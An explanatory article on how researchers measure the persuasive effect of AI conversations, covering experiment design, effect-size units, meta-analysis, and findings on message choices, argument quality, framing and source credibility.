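# How large AI persuasion is, and what research on persuasive messages says about measuring it

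## What a persuasion experiment measures

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do, usually through written conversation. Most of the systems used are large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which developers train on enormous amounts of text until they can write prose and answer questions. A model instructed to argue for a policy or a candidate can do so with anyone who types back. Researchers have measured the results in experiments with tens of thousands of people, and most of those experiments use a design much older than the models.

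The design comes from message-effects research, the experimental study of how the content, source and form of a message change what its recipients believe, intend or do. Carl Hovland, a psychologist who had tested training films on American soldiers during the Second World War, built the first large programme of such experiments at Yale after the war. His group varied one thing at a time, such as the credibility of a text's supposed author, and compared the opinions of people who had read the different versions. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2021) adopts a definition that most of the field would accept, in which persuasion is a deliberate and successful attempt to influence someone's state of mind through communication, while leaving them some freedom to refuse.

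Most experiments track an attitude, meaning how favourably a person evaluates something, such as a policy, a party or a product. One common model, which Druckman sets out, treats an attitude as the sum of a person's evaluations of an object's attributes, each weighted by how much that attribute matters to them. Someone may rate a new housing development +40 for its effect on the economy and −20 for its effect on the environment. With equal weights, their attitude is +10. If a message leads them to give the economy 70% of the weight, their attitude rises to +22, even though their beliefs about the development have not changed. Researchers who ask only for an overall rating can detect the rise but cannot tell whether it came from a change in weights or in beliefs.

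### One experiment, step by step

Suppose 1,500 people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each of them at random to one of three groups of 500. The first group reads a 200-word persuasive text. The second spends ten minutes in conversation with a language model that has instructions to argue for the policy. The third chats with the same model about holidays. Everyone then rates the policy again. Invented but realistic averages might look like this:

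| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday chat | 45 | 46 |
| Persuasive text | 45 | 52 |
| Persuasive conversation | 45 | 55 |

The conversation group moved by 10 points, but the holiday group also moved by 1 point without hearing any argument, perhaps because people who answer a question twice drift a little. Random assignment makes the three groups alike on average in everything except what happened between the two ratings, so the holiday group's final rating is the best estimate of where the others would have ended up without persuasion. The effect of the conversation is therefore 55 − 46 = 9 points, and the effect of the text is 6.

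The holiday chat is an active control, meaning it resembles the treatment in length and form but leaves out the persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used one in an experiment much like the invented one, with human persuaders alongside the AI systems. Participants answered three 0–100 items about one of ten British policy positions, conversed by text for a median of 14 minutes, and answered again, while the control group talked to ChatGPT about something non-political. Control participants in *DeliberationBench* (2026) talked to a model about travel. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had its control group watch a video on an unrelated topic, which takes up the time but would not control for any effect of simply chatting with a machine. No active control solves the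 problem that people who have just been argued with for ten minutes can guess which answer the researchers are waiting for, unlike people who have been discussing holidays.

The first rating also reduces noise. People's attitudes differ from one another far more than any message changes them. If final ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) of 30 points, and each group has 500 people, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about ±3.7 points. The 3-point gap between text and conversation would fall within that margin. Researchers therefore adjust each final rating for the same person's first one. If the two ratings correlate at 0.9, the margin shrinks to about ±1.6 points, and the 3-point gap can be detected.

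### Absolute and relative effects

The invented experiment has two kinds of effect. An absolute effect is the change that a message or conversation produces compared with no persuasion on the issue, which is 6 points for the text and 9 for the conversation. A relative effect is the difference between two attempts at persuasion, here 3 points. A campaigner needs the absolute effect to decide whether to campaign at all, and the relative effect to choose between two drafts after deciding to campaign.

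A relative effect, the difference between two messages' effects, doesn't show how persuasive either message is. If one leaflet moves people by 20 points and another by 21, the relative effect is only one point, even though both leaflets work extremely well. Two useless leaflets would also differ by about zero. Most experiments in the older literature compare two versions of a message and have no group that receives no message. The small effects they report (a typical average is r = 0.10, on a scale explained below) are therefore differences between messages, but people regularly misread them as proof that persuasion is weak.

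Large AI experiments often report both kinds. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a static text by the model GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points against the control group, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.94 points further. The same experiments tested personalization, which means giving the model information about the person it is talking to. Conversations without personalization moved people by 8.5 points, and adding it moved them another 0.43 points. It is consistent to conclude from these data that AI conversation has a sizeable effect and that personalization has a tiny one.

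The choice of control group determines which kind of effect a study can report. In the policy experiments of *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), control participants had to go through six flip cards of ready-made arguments for the side the experimenters had assigned, which is itself a persuasive treatment. If cards like these moved people by 6 points and a chatbot moved them by 9, the measured difference would be only 3 points, and the chatbot would look much weaker than an identical one in a study whose control group chatted about travel.

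### From points to d and r

Points on a 0–100 scale are easy to picture, but studies do not all use that scale. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) gathered just seven studies and found among them 5-point scales, 7-point scales, 101-point scales and yes/no outcomes. To put such results side by side, researchers divide each difference by the standard deviation of the outcome:

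d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

Hedges' g is the same quantity with a small correction for small samples. The other common unit, r, is the correlation between which group a person was in and how that person answered. For two groups of equal size the conversions are

r = d / √(d² + 4)  and  d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29, so 30 is a reasonable estimate for a divided public. With that figure, a 10-point shift is d = 10/30 = 0.33, and r = 0.33/√(0.11 + 4) = 0.16. Converting from r back to points, r = 0.10 gives d = 0.20, or about 6 points. The table uses the same assumed standard deviation for the results from *The levers of political persuasion* and adds two results from the later experiment in which the human persuaders were championship debaters.

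| Contrast | Kind of effect | Points | d | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static AI text against control | absolute | 6.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| AI conversation against static AI text | relative | 2.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| AI conversation without personalization against control | absolute | 8.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Personalized against unpersonalized conversation | relative | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Elite debaters against control | absolute | 8.3 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
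| AI against elite debaters | relative | 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The effect of the static text and the typical difference between two versions of a message are both r = 0.10, but they are not comparable because the first was measured against no text and the second against another text.

Standardizing also involves a hidden choice of which standard deviation to divide by. Dividing the 10-point shift by a standard deviation of 20 points gives d = 0.50, while dividing by 40 gives d = 0.25, though people have moved just as far. An analyst can also divide by the standard deviation left after adjusting for first ratings, which gives a much larger d. If the two ratings correlate at 0.9, that standard deviation is about 13 points, and the same shift becomes d = 0.76. Group sizes affect r as well. *DeliberationBench* put 75% of its participants in the discussion group and 25% in the control group, and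 with that split a d of 0.33 corresponds to r = 0.14, compared with 0.16 for equal groups. Both measures are still useful, but two standardized effects are comparable only to the extent that their denominators match.

Studies can report their results in a common unit and still measure different outcomes. The studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* measured attitude change, intentions, compliance, and how effective people judged a message to be. That judgment is an opinion about the message and may have little to do with whether it worked.

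Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, advise against using fixed labels or squaring r to judge whether an effect is large. Squaring turns an r of 0.16 into "under 3% of the variance", which makes a ten-point shift sound negligible. They regard an r of 0.05, or 3 points on the scale used here, as very small for explaining a single event but potentially consequential once events add up.

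### Two kinds of percentage point

Researchers usually call a point on the 0–100 scale a "percentage point", but pollsters use the same term for a change in the share of people who say yes. The two measures can differ widely. If 100 people all move from 30 to 40, the mean rises by 10 points but the share above the midpoint stays at zero. If they all move from 45 to 55, the mean still rises by 10 points, but the share above the midpoint rises from zero to 100%. The two figures agree only in special cases, such as when ten people move from 0 to 100 and the other ninety don't change.

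Real publics fall somewhere in between. If attitudes follow a rough bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 30, about 43% of people are above the midpoint. If everyone moves up by 10 points, about 57% are. The 10-point shift in the mean raises the share above the midpoint by about 13 points. The increase would be smaller if the public started far from the midpoint.

Hackenburg and colleagues report their comparison of AI and human persuaders in both units. Among participants who began opposed to the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, against 24–34% for the various kinds of human persuader, an average gap of 16.5 percentage points. On the 0–100 scale, over all participants, the AI systems led the same human groups by roughly 4 to 8 points. The two results differ partly because the units differ and partly because the first counts only opponents,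 who have the most room to move. In their donation experiment, a percentage point means one penny of a £1 bonus.

Percentages need even more care than percentage points. In *The levers of political persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompting models to supply facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt did, with an effect of 10.60 points rather than 8.34. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that when the model had personal information about its debating opponent, it raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2% relative to human debaters. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An 81.2% increase in the odds turns a 50% chance into 64.4%, a gain of about 14 percentage points, but turns a 10% chance into about 17%, a gain of about 7. The 81.2% is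 also only the difference between the model and human debaters, not the model's full effect.

Meta-analysts who have only the two shares can still estimate d. They divide one group's odds by the other's, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by √3/π, about 0.55. For the move from 43% to 57% this gives 0.29, close to the true 0.33. *Converting Between r, d, and Odds Ratios*, a guide to software for such conversions, gives a similar example, with salaries divided into "high" and "low". In it, 82.5% of non-senior workers and 58.2% of senior ones have low salaries, and from those shares the guide estimates a gap of about 0.73 standard deviations.

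### Averages over many studies

A single experiment tests particular messages on particular people. A meta-analysis combines many experiments. Persuasion researchers usually use a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study because the topics, audiences and messages differ. It estimates the average of those true effects and their spread.

In an invented example, five studies each compare message form A with form B. A's measured advantage is 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 points. Each result has a standard error of 1, meaning that chance in who took part typically shifts it by about a point. Because the studies are equally precise, they get equal weight, and the average is 3. The variance of the five results (their squared distances from 3, summed and divided by four) is 10. Chance alone would produce a variance of 1, so the remaining 9 must reflect real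 differences between the studies. Its square root, 3 points, is the estimated spread of the true effects. If the studies differed in precision, the analyst would weight each by 1/(standard error² + 9), so that large studies counted for more without dominating the average.

These numbers give two intervals. The confidence interval is for the average effect, which has a standard error of √(10/5) = 1.4. The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.4, or 0.2 to 5.8. It excludes zero, so form A probably does better on average. The prediction interval is for the effect in the next study. It has to allow for the real spread in effects as well as the uncertainty in the average, and with only five studies the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.18. That gives 3 ± 3.18 × √(9 + 2), or −7.6 to 13.6, so the next campaign to choose form A could gain a lot or lose a fair amount.

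With 500 studies of the same kind, the confidence interval would narrow to between 2.7 and 3.3. The prediction interval would still run from about −2.9 to 8.9, because more data doesn't remove real differences between studies. Form B would be the better choice in roughly one application out of six.

Published meta-analyses often report I² instead, which is the percentage of the observed variation that chance does not explain. Because I² is a proportion, a campaigner cannot learn from it how much results vary. In the invented set it is 90%. If every number in that set were divided by ten, the advantages would run from 0.7 to −0.1 with standard errors of 0.1, and the five results would lie within a single point of one another, but I² would still be 90%.

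The same logic applies to persuaders, and to anything else an experiment has several of. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the debaters' average effect was 8.3 points, with a confidence interval of 6.8 to 9.7 that describes debaters as a group. They estimated a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points between persuaders, so a new debater's effect would probably be within 1.5 points of the average. The effect of choosing one version of a message over another is much less dependable. For nearly all such choices with enough studies to check, the prediction interval includes effects in both directions.

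## How much argument quality, framing and other message choices matter

The writer of a persuasive message has to choose, for example, whether to use a story or statistics, and whether to present one side of the argument or both. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, each on a different choice, to find out how much such choices affect persuasion. Together the meta-analyses cover 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants.

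The two researchers searched six databases for meta-analyses available by November 2019. They kept those that covered experiments comparing two versions of a message, with beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour as the outcome. A meta-analysis also needed at least ten effects, because prediction intervals based on fewer are too imprecise to be useful. When several meta-analyses covered the same message choice, the researchers used the one with the most effects. They excluded comparisons with no message, so every figure in the review is the effect of one message relative to another. For example, they excluded a meta-analysis that compared people who read a persuasive story with people who read nothing on the subject, but included one that compared stories with other kinds of persuasive text. The review also leaves out studies of who delivers the message, which belong to a separate literature.

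O'Keefe and Hoeken converted every effect to r and ran the same random-effects analysis on each set. The 30 resulting averages range from −0.010 to 0.287, with a median of 0.10, or about 6 points on a 0–100 scale. They cite earlier summaries with similar results: Dillard's average of 0.18 across nine meta-analyses in 1998, Weber and Popova's median of 0.11 across 206 effects in 2012, and a median of 0.13 from Rains and colleagues in 2018.

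Those summaries barely covered the large variation in effects. The median prediction interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.37, or from 10 points worse to 24 points better on the same scale, and 28 of the 30 intervals include zero. A choice with the median interval would be the wrong one roughly one time in five.

The table shows nine of the 30. A positive number means the form named first persuaded more. The points column again assumes a standard deviation of 30.

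| Choice | Effects | Mean r | Mean in points | 95% prediction interval (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided or one-sided | 107 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Gain frame or loss frame | 165 | 0.02 | 1 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Statistical or narrative evidence | 16 | 0.04 | 3 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Narrative or non-narrative message | 34 | 0.07 | 4 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Strong or weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | 6 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
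| Humorous or not | 58 | 0.12 | 7 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 13 | 0.19 | 12 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 14 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Disrupt-then-reframe or reframe only | 14 | 0.29 | 18 | 0.23 to 0.35 |

The last two rows are the only ones in the set whose intervals exclude zero. Disrupt-then-reframe is a sales technique in which the seller says something slightly confusing, such as a price in pennies, and then gives a reason to buy. The comparison group hears only the reason. The 14 studies of this technique found very similar effects, but they averaged just 79 participants each. A study of that size needs a result of about r = 0.22 to reach statistical significance, so the effects could look similar because only significant results were published.

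### Specifying the conditions

Most persuasion researchers would expect averages like these to hide differences between messages and audiences. For example, humour might persuade a bored audience but irritate an attentive one, and the average would then describe neither. A condition that changes the size or direction of an effect is called a moderator. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined every message or audience moderator that the original meta-analysts had coded and that applied to at least ten effects. They did the same for pairs of moderators, such as satire shown to people with little involvement in the topic.

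| | No condition | One condition | Two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages computed | 30 | 93 | 214 |
| Median r | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Median width of prediction interval | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Intervals that include zero | 93% | 97% | 99% |

The columns are not fully comparable, because only 15 of the 30 choices had enough studies for one condition and only nine had enough for two. O'Keefe and Hoeken therefore also calculated a best case. For each choice, they took the single condition with the largest average effect and measured how far it exceeded that choice's overall average. The median gain in r was 0.06 for single conditions and 0.07 for pairs. Even these gains are probably overestimates, because chance tends to inflate the largest of several noisy averages.

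They ran a second best-case analysis, this time for consistency, using the condition with the narrowest prediction interval. The median width fell from 0.52 to 0.40 with one condition and from 0.45 to 0.30 with two. But the median average effect in those narrow cases was only 0.08 with one condition and 0.03 with two. Most conditions that gave dependable results were ones where the choice made little difference, and the conditions with the largest average effects had intervals at least as wide as before. Printed stories had a statistically significant average advantage over other printed messages (r = 0.055), but the prediction interval extends down to −0.127, so a story could still do worse in a given case.

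O'Keefe and Hoeken acknowledge that the moderators in these data are crude. Meta-analysts code what they can find in a research report, such as the medium or the audience's sex, so a subtler condition, or a combination of three or four conditions, could still matter. But the data do rule out the possibility that the obvious conditions turn small, erratic effects into large, dependable ones.

### Argument quality

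Good arguments persuade better than bad ones, by r = 0.19 or about 12 points. Interpreting this difference takes some care, because researchers decide which arguments are good in an unusual way.

Most of the experiments test the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in full in 1986. Elaboration is how much a person thinks about the arguments in a message. In this model, people who are motivated and able to think about the arguments take the central route, accepting or rejecting the claim on the strength of those arguments. Others take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's prestige or the number of arguments. The model therefore predicts that argument quality will matter more when people think harder, for example when they are buying a house rather than detergent.

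Christopher Carpenter tested this prediction in a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, the results broadly confirmed it. The 13 effects behind the figure of 0.19 also come from his data.

Finding that strong arguments persuade people better is nearly circular if the arguments were called strong because they persuaded people in earlier tests. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes an earlier remark by O'Keefe that this is rather like announcing that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* (O'Keefe, 2003) describes the two-step procedure that Petty and Cacioppo recommended. One group of people first rates a pool of arguments for persuasiveness, and the researcher builds one message from the high scorers and another from the low scorers. A second group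 then reports its thoughts while reading the messages, and the arguments count as strong if those thoughts are mostly favourable and weak if they are mostly unfavourable. The main experiment then finds that attentive readers prefer the strong arguments.

The objection also matters in practice, because a writer who asks how to produce a strong argument learns only that readers should respond well to it. O'Keefe makes the same complaint about research on vivid and frightening messages, where experimenters have often classified messages by how vivid people said they seemed or how frightened people said they felt. Areni, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, calls argument quality an "expedient methodological tool" in this literature, meaning that researchers used it to detect elaboration without developing a theory of what makes an argument good.

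The correlation of r = 0.19 is therefore best read as the benefit of pretesting. A campaign that tests arguments on one group and uses the winners on a similar group will usually do better than if it had used the losers. The same applies to anyone who can test many messages cheaply. But the figure is a poor guide to how much more persuasive the arguments would be if they were more valid.

The arguments that pretests had picked out as strong also did better on a checklist from argumentation theory. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* examined the 18 arguments that Petty and Cacioppo had used in many of their experiments, all of them for making American students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. One strong argument was that grades at Duke University had risen by 31% after such an exam was introduced, compared with 8% at similar universities without one. The weak arguments included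 the claims that the exam would increase students' anxiety and that it would win more support from parents. Two judges answered the checklist's questions for each argument, such as whether the evidence had another plausible explanation. About 90% of the answers for the strong arguments were favourable and 3% were unfavourable, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones.

The arguments differed in more than logic, though. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) split argument quality into how likely the promised consequence is and how desirable it would be. When they asked participants about Petty and Cacioppo's arguments, the participants saw a difference in desirability but not in likelihood. The judges with the checklist found differences in both. Ordinary readers may have preferred higher starting salaries to more anxiety without noticing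 which claims had better support.

Separating the attractiveness of a claimed benefit from the strength of the argument for it requires messages that differ in only one of the two. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* gives an example. The strong version was a claim that grades rose by 34% after an exam was introduced. The weak version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period. The benefit is equally attractive in both, but in the second the tutorials may have caused it. With this kind of definition, a writer can deliberately produce a weaker argument before anyone has read it.

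The circularity is only partial. Pretests more or less guarantee that attentive people will prefer the strong arguments, but not that this preference will shrink among people who pay less attention. The second prediction failed in one large test. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same set of published experiments, compared people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") with people who don't. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* reports that the project's 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, with an effect equivalent to r = 0.18, almost exactly Carpenter's figure. But need for cognition made no reliable difference to the gap.

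Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication had several limitations. Replies like this lead critics to call the model unfalsifiable, but Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested this one by running a revised procedure alongside the Many Labs one. The predicted pattern appeared only with the revised procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then repeated the comparison in nine locations with 1,219 people. The revised procedure again produced the pattern, but a much weaker one (a partial correlation of about 0.16), and they could not confirm that it worked better than the original.

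*Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* found no sign of the pattern. Argument quality and the reliability of the source both mattered, regardless of how much thought the message received. But participants were judging how far a fictional character would believe a claim, so the experiment is better evidence of how people think persuasion works than of how it actually works. On balance, thinking harder probably makes people more sensitive to argument quality, but by much less than the early experiments suggested.

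### Gain and loss framing

A gain-framed message describes the benefits of doing something, such as healthy skin from using sunscreen, while a loss-framed message describes the harms of not doing it. No message choice in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review has more evidence behind it. By 2006, O'Keefe and Jensen had collected 165 effects from 50,780 participants. The average advantage of gain frames is r = 0.016, or one point, and its confidence interval includes zero. A new comparison could plausibly favour the loss frame by as much as 9 points or the gain frame by as much as 11.

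An average near zero can hide two real effects that cancel out, and Rothman and Salovey proposed such a pair in 1997. They drew on the idea that people accept more risk when thinking about losses. Cancer screening feels risky because it may find something, so they predicted that loss frames would work better for encouraging people to get screened. Using sunscreen carries no such risk, so gain frames should work better for prevention.

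The spread of the 165 effects limits how much this idea could improve a message. Their prediction interval implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.08 around the average. If half the studies concerned detection and half prevention, and this distinction explained all the variation, gain frames would have an advantage of r = 0.10 in prevention and loss frames 0.07 in detection, or about 6 and 4 points. A larger effect could exist only in a smaller group of studies. Topic, audience, wording and many other factors also cause effects to vary, so the distinction must matter less than in this example.

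Bartels and colleagues later suggested that the effect of framing depends on perceived risk rather than on the type of behaviour. On this view, a gain frame should work better for people who find screening reassuring, and a loss frame for people who dread it. O'Keefe and Hoeken could not tell how many studies had properly tested this revised version, and they found that the evidence did not clearly support it. They accept that subtler moderators of this kind might one day change their conclusions. For now, advice to use loss frames in screening campaigns relies on a prediction that its supporters have had to revise, and the choice of frame makes an average difference of one point.

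### Amount and type of evidence

Of the ordinary features of an argument, only added evidence reliably made messages more persuasive. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive than messages with less by r = 0.23, or 14 points, with a prediction interval of about 2 to 26 points. This matters for AI persuasion because language models can very easily fill a conversation with facts.

However, the experiments are all four decades old. The data come from James Stiff's 1985 doctoral dissertation, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, which reviewed research on how supporting information affects attitudes, and from an article he published in 1986. The 31 effects are based on 4,697 participants, about 150 per effect. Stiff expected the benefit of evidence to depend on how involved people were and how much they already knew.

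In a more modern comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect near the bottom of the range. Telling models to supply facts and evidence increased persuasion by 2.3 points over a basic prompt (r = 0.04). A model with a basic prompt probably offers plenty of facts already, so this compared a lot of evidence with even more, whereas the older experiments could compare some evidence with hardly any. The first few facts may well persuade more than later ones.

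The type of evidence seems to matter less than the amount. Statistics were more persuasive than anecdotes by an average of 3 points, which is within the margin of error, and the interval runs from 19 points in favour of anecdotes to 25 in favour of statistics. Messages told as stories were more persuasive than other messages by an average of 4 points. These findings are compatible because a writer can support an argument with a single patient's experience without turning the whole message into a story. Both average differences are so small relative to the variation that a campaign would learn more from testing its own drafts than from a general rule to use statistics or stories.

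Citing a source for the facts adds about 4 points (r = 0.07). *Argumentation explicitness and persuasive effect* (1998), a meta-analysis of this question, left out studies that varied other kinds of explicitness, such as whether the message stated its overall conclusion. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's data, the average effect is r = 0.10 for stating the conclusion, 0.10 for making a specific recommendation, and 0.14 for spelling out the arguments. Being explicit seems fairly likely to help, although all four prediction intervals include zero.

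### Reasons the true effects could be smaller or larger

O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that even these modest averages may be too high, because studies that find small effects are less likely to be published. The studies in their 30 meta-analyses had a median of 161 participants. A study needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = 0.10, and one with 161 has only about a 25% chance. If the true effect is 0.10 and journals publish only significant results in the expected direction, published studies of this size will report an average effect of about 0.20.

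This probably affects some rows more than others. Researchers who add humour or stronger arguments usually expect them to help and may leave disappointing results unpublished, which would inflate the average effect. For a choice such as gain versus loss framing, a significant result in either direction is publishable. Selecting for significance in both directions would leave the average near zero but exaggerate the spread, making the prediction interval too wide. *Message Generalizations That Support Evidence-Based Persuasive Message Design* recommends that reviewers include unpublished studies and studies in languages other than English, which would reduce both distortions.

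Other problems push the estimates down. If half the participants skim a message and respond to neither version, a real difference of 12 points among the careful readers becomes an average of 6. *Exposing omitted moderators* found evidence of such dilution in five preregistered studies with over 11,000 respondents, recruited through one in-person and ten online panels. The effectiveness of many text-based interventions depended on people's attentiveness, experience and two kinds of intelligence, which experimenters rarely measure. Differences in these traits partly explained why the same experiment gave different results in different panels. Measuring them would therefore explain some of the variation that is now unexplained. It would help persuaders less, because a campaign cannot choose how attentive the public is.

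A message can also suit some recipients better than others, and an average over all recipients would miss that. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) gathered 702 experiments on matching messages to people's goals, needs and values. The closest message choice in O'Keefe and Hoeken's set is tailoring an advertisement to a culture's values, which had an effect of r = 0.07, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.36.

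Some of the inconsistency must come from how researchers construct the two versions of a message. Communication researchers call a variable more or less reconstructable, depending on how closely its definition fixes what changes between the versions. Two experimenters testing the "but you are free" technique, which adds a reminder that the listener can refuse, will make almost the same change to their messages, while two who add humour may have only that aim in common, and one may fail to be funny. More reconstructable variables should therefore give more consistent effects, and the prediction intervals largely fit this. They are 0.35 wide for "but you are free" and 0.32 for turning statements into rhetorical questions, compared with 0.80 for humour and 0.95 for the strength of a threat. The fit is loose, since speaking rate is easy to define but has an interval 0.88 wide, though "faster"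 still leaves open how much faster.

So when a variable is loosely defined, the average describes whatever mix of jokes or threats the experimenters happened to write. Weak attempts at humour count as much as good ones. A skilled writer might do considerably better than 7 points, but the same interval also allows for writers who do considerably worse.

O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence on whether the gains from several message choices add up when a persuader combines them. If they do, and a story, a clear conclusion and more evidence each add 4, 6 and 14 points respectively, a message with all three would gain 24 points over one with none. In related research on combining techniques for changing behaviour, combinations sometimes did better than single techniques, sometimes no better and sometimes worse.

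## How much the source of a message matters

O'Keefe and Hoeken's review covers what a message contains but not who delivers it. To test the effect of a source, researchers give everyone the same words and change only the name attached. In 1951 Hovland and his colleague Walter Weiss had people read articles on four topics, telling some readers that an article came from a credible source and others that it came from one that was not credible. An article on atomic submarines, for example, carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper.

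Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) calculated effect sizes for these comparisons in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*. The credible name's advantage was d = 0.83 for the submarine article, or about 25 points if the standard deviation is again 30, but almost zero (d = 0.03) for an article on the future of cinemas. Each comparison involved only about 60 people and has a margin of error of about ±15 points, so the four-topic average of 13 points is a better guide than either extreme.

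An advantage of this kind is relative, so it could mean that Oppenheimer's name helped, that *Pravda*'s hurt, or both. Finding out which would require another group that read the article with no name attached, and most of the experiments that Kumkale and colleagues collected had no such group.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

People find a source credible when they think it knows the truth (expertise) and will tell it (trustworthiness). Wilson and Sherrell in 1993 and Pornpitakpan in 2004 reviewed the research on source effects. Kumkale and colleagues later analysed a narrower set of experiments, which had to measure attitudes at least twice after the message and show that participants found one source more credible than the other. Their average therefore describes the effect of credentials that people noticed and believed. After dropping one extreme result, they had 53 comparisons with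 4,502 participants.

On average, the more credible source had an advantage of d = 0.42 (r = 0.21), or about 13 points. That is twice the median for the message choices in the previous section. It is also more dependable, since the variance between studies implies a prediction interval from about −1 to 26 points. But experimenters usually picked sources that differed widely in credibility. A health agency deciding which of two respected doctors should sign a letter would probably gain much less from choosing the more credible one.

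Credibility mattered most when people had little other information. The table shows the credible source's advantage soon after the message and again about two weeks later, on average.

| What people had beforehand | Comparisons | Soon after (d) | Later (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 16 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No attitude, high knowledge | 8 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| An attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 15 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
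| An attitude, high knowledge | 14 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The first row corresponds to an immediate advantage of about 23 points and the last to about 7. Someone who already has a view on gun control can draw on that view, but someone reading about an invented product has only the message and its author to go on. Among people forming a new attitude, repeating the message also reduced the advantage, which was 0.78 after a single exposure and 0.53 with repetition.

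These results narrow the scope of the elaboration likelihood model's account of cues such as the speaker's prestige. Knowledge significantly changed the effect of credibility among people with no prior attitude, as the model predicts, but not among people who already had one.

The gap between new and existing attitudes may be somewhat exaggerated, though. Kumkale and colleagues inferred from each topic whether participants were likely to have an attitude already, so the two sets of experiments could differ in other ways. The experiments on new attitudes were also small, with at most 96 participants at the first measurement, so selective publication could have inflated their average effect. The 12 comparisons with the most participants all concerned existing attitudes, and their average effect was just 0.22. Kumkale and colleagues did search for unpublished work, including dissertations, which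 should limit the effect of selective publication.

The credible source's overall advantage fell from 0.42 to 0.23 by the later measurement. Among groups that read a message with no named source, persuasion fell by only about 0.07 standard deviations over time. People therefore seem to lose track of the source faster than the arguments lose their effect. This may also help explain the sleeper effect, in which messages from distrusted sources become more persuasive over time.

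### AI as the source

If people treat "an AI wrote this" as a sign of low credibility, AI should persuade less than humans do with the same words. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 randomized experiments comparing AI and human communicators, with 53,977 participants, and found the two equally persuasive overall. AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do, but there was no significant difference for perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour.

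Huang and Wang's article appeared online in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, so much of the research it covers predates conversational language models. Its AI communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. *When Artificial Intelligence Voices Human Concerns*, an experiment on climate messages, used an older kind of AI voice, which came from a Chinese news app and was obviously a machine's. Huang and Wang's result is useful evidence of how people respond to machines in such roles, but we can learn little from it about whether a current model can argue as well as a person, because most of those machines could not answer an objection.

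*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the label alone. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a text by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others were told that a human policy expert had, and a third group saw no label. About nine in ten people who saw a label believed it.

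Support rose by an average of 9.7 points between the first and second ratings, but there was no control group, so some of that rise may be drift. Support rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label (confidence interval −2.9 to +0.8). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points. Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison with no label more relevant to labelling laws, because human writing would normally carry no label under them.

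This setting was favourable for finding a source effect, because the researchers had chosen policies that few people had firm views on and participants read the text once. In similar conditions, Kumkale and colleagues found that credibility made a difference of more than 20 points. The AI label clearly had no effect of that size. However, both labels described the source as an expert, and a plain "AI-generated" label might do worse. The interval also includes a penalty of almost 3 points, which is as large as the advantage of an AI conversation over a static AI text in *The levers of political persuasion*. Older participants did respond 3.1 points less to the AI label than to the human one.

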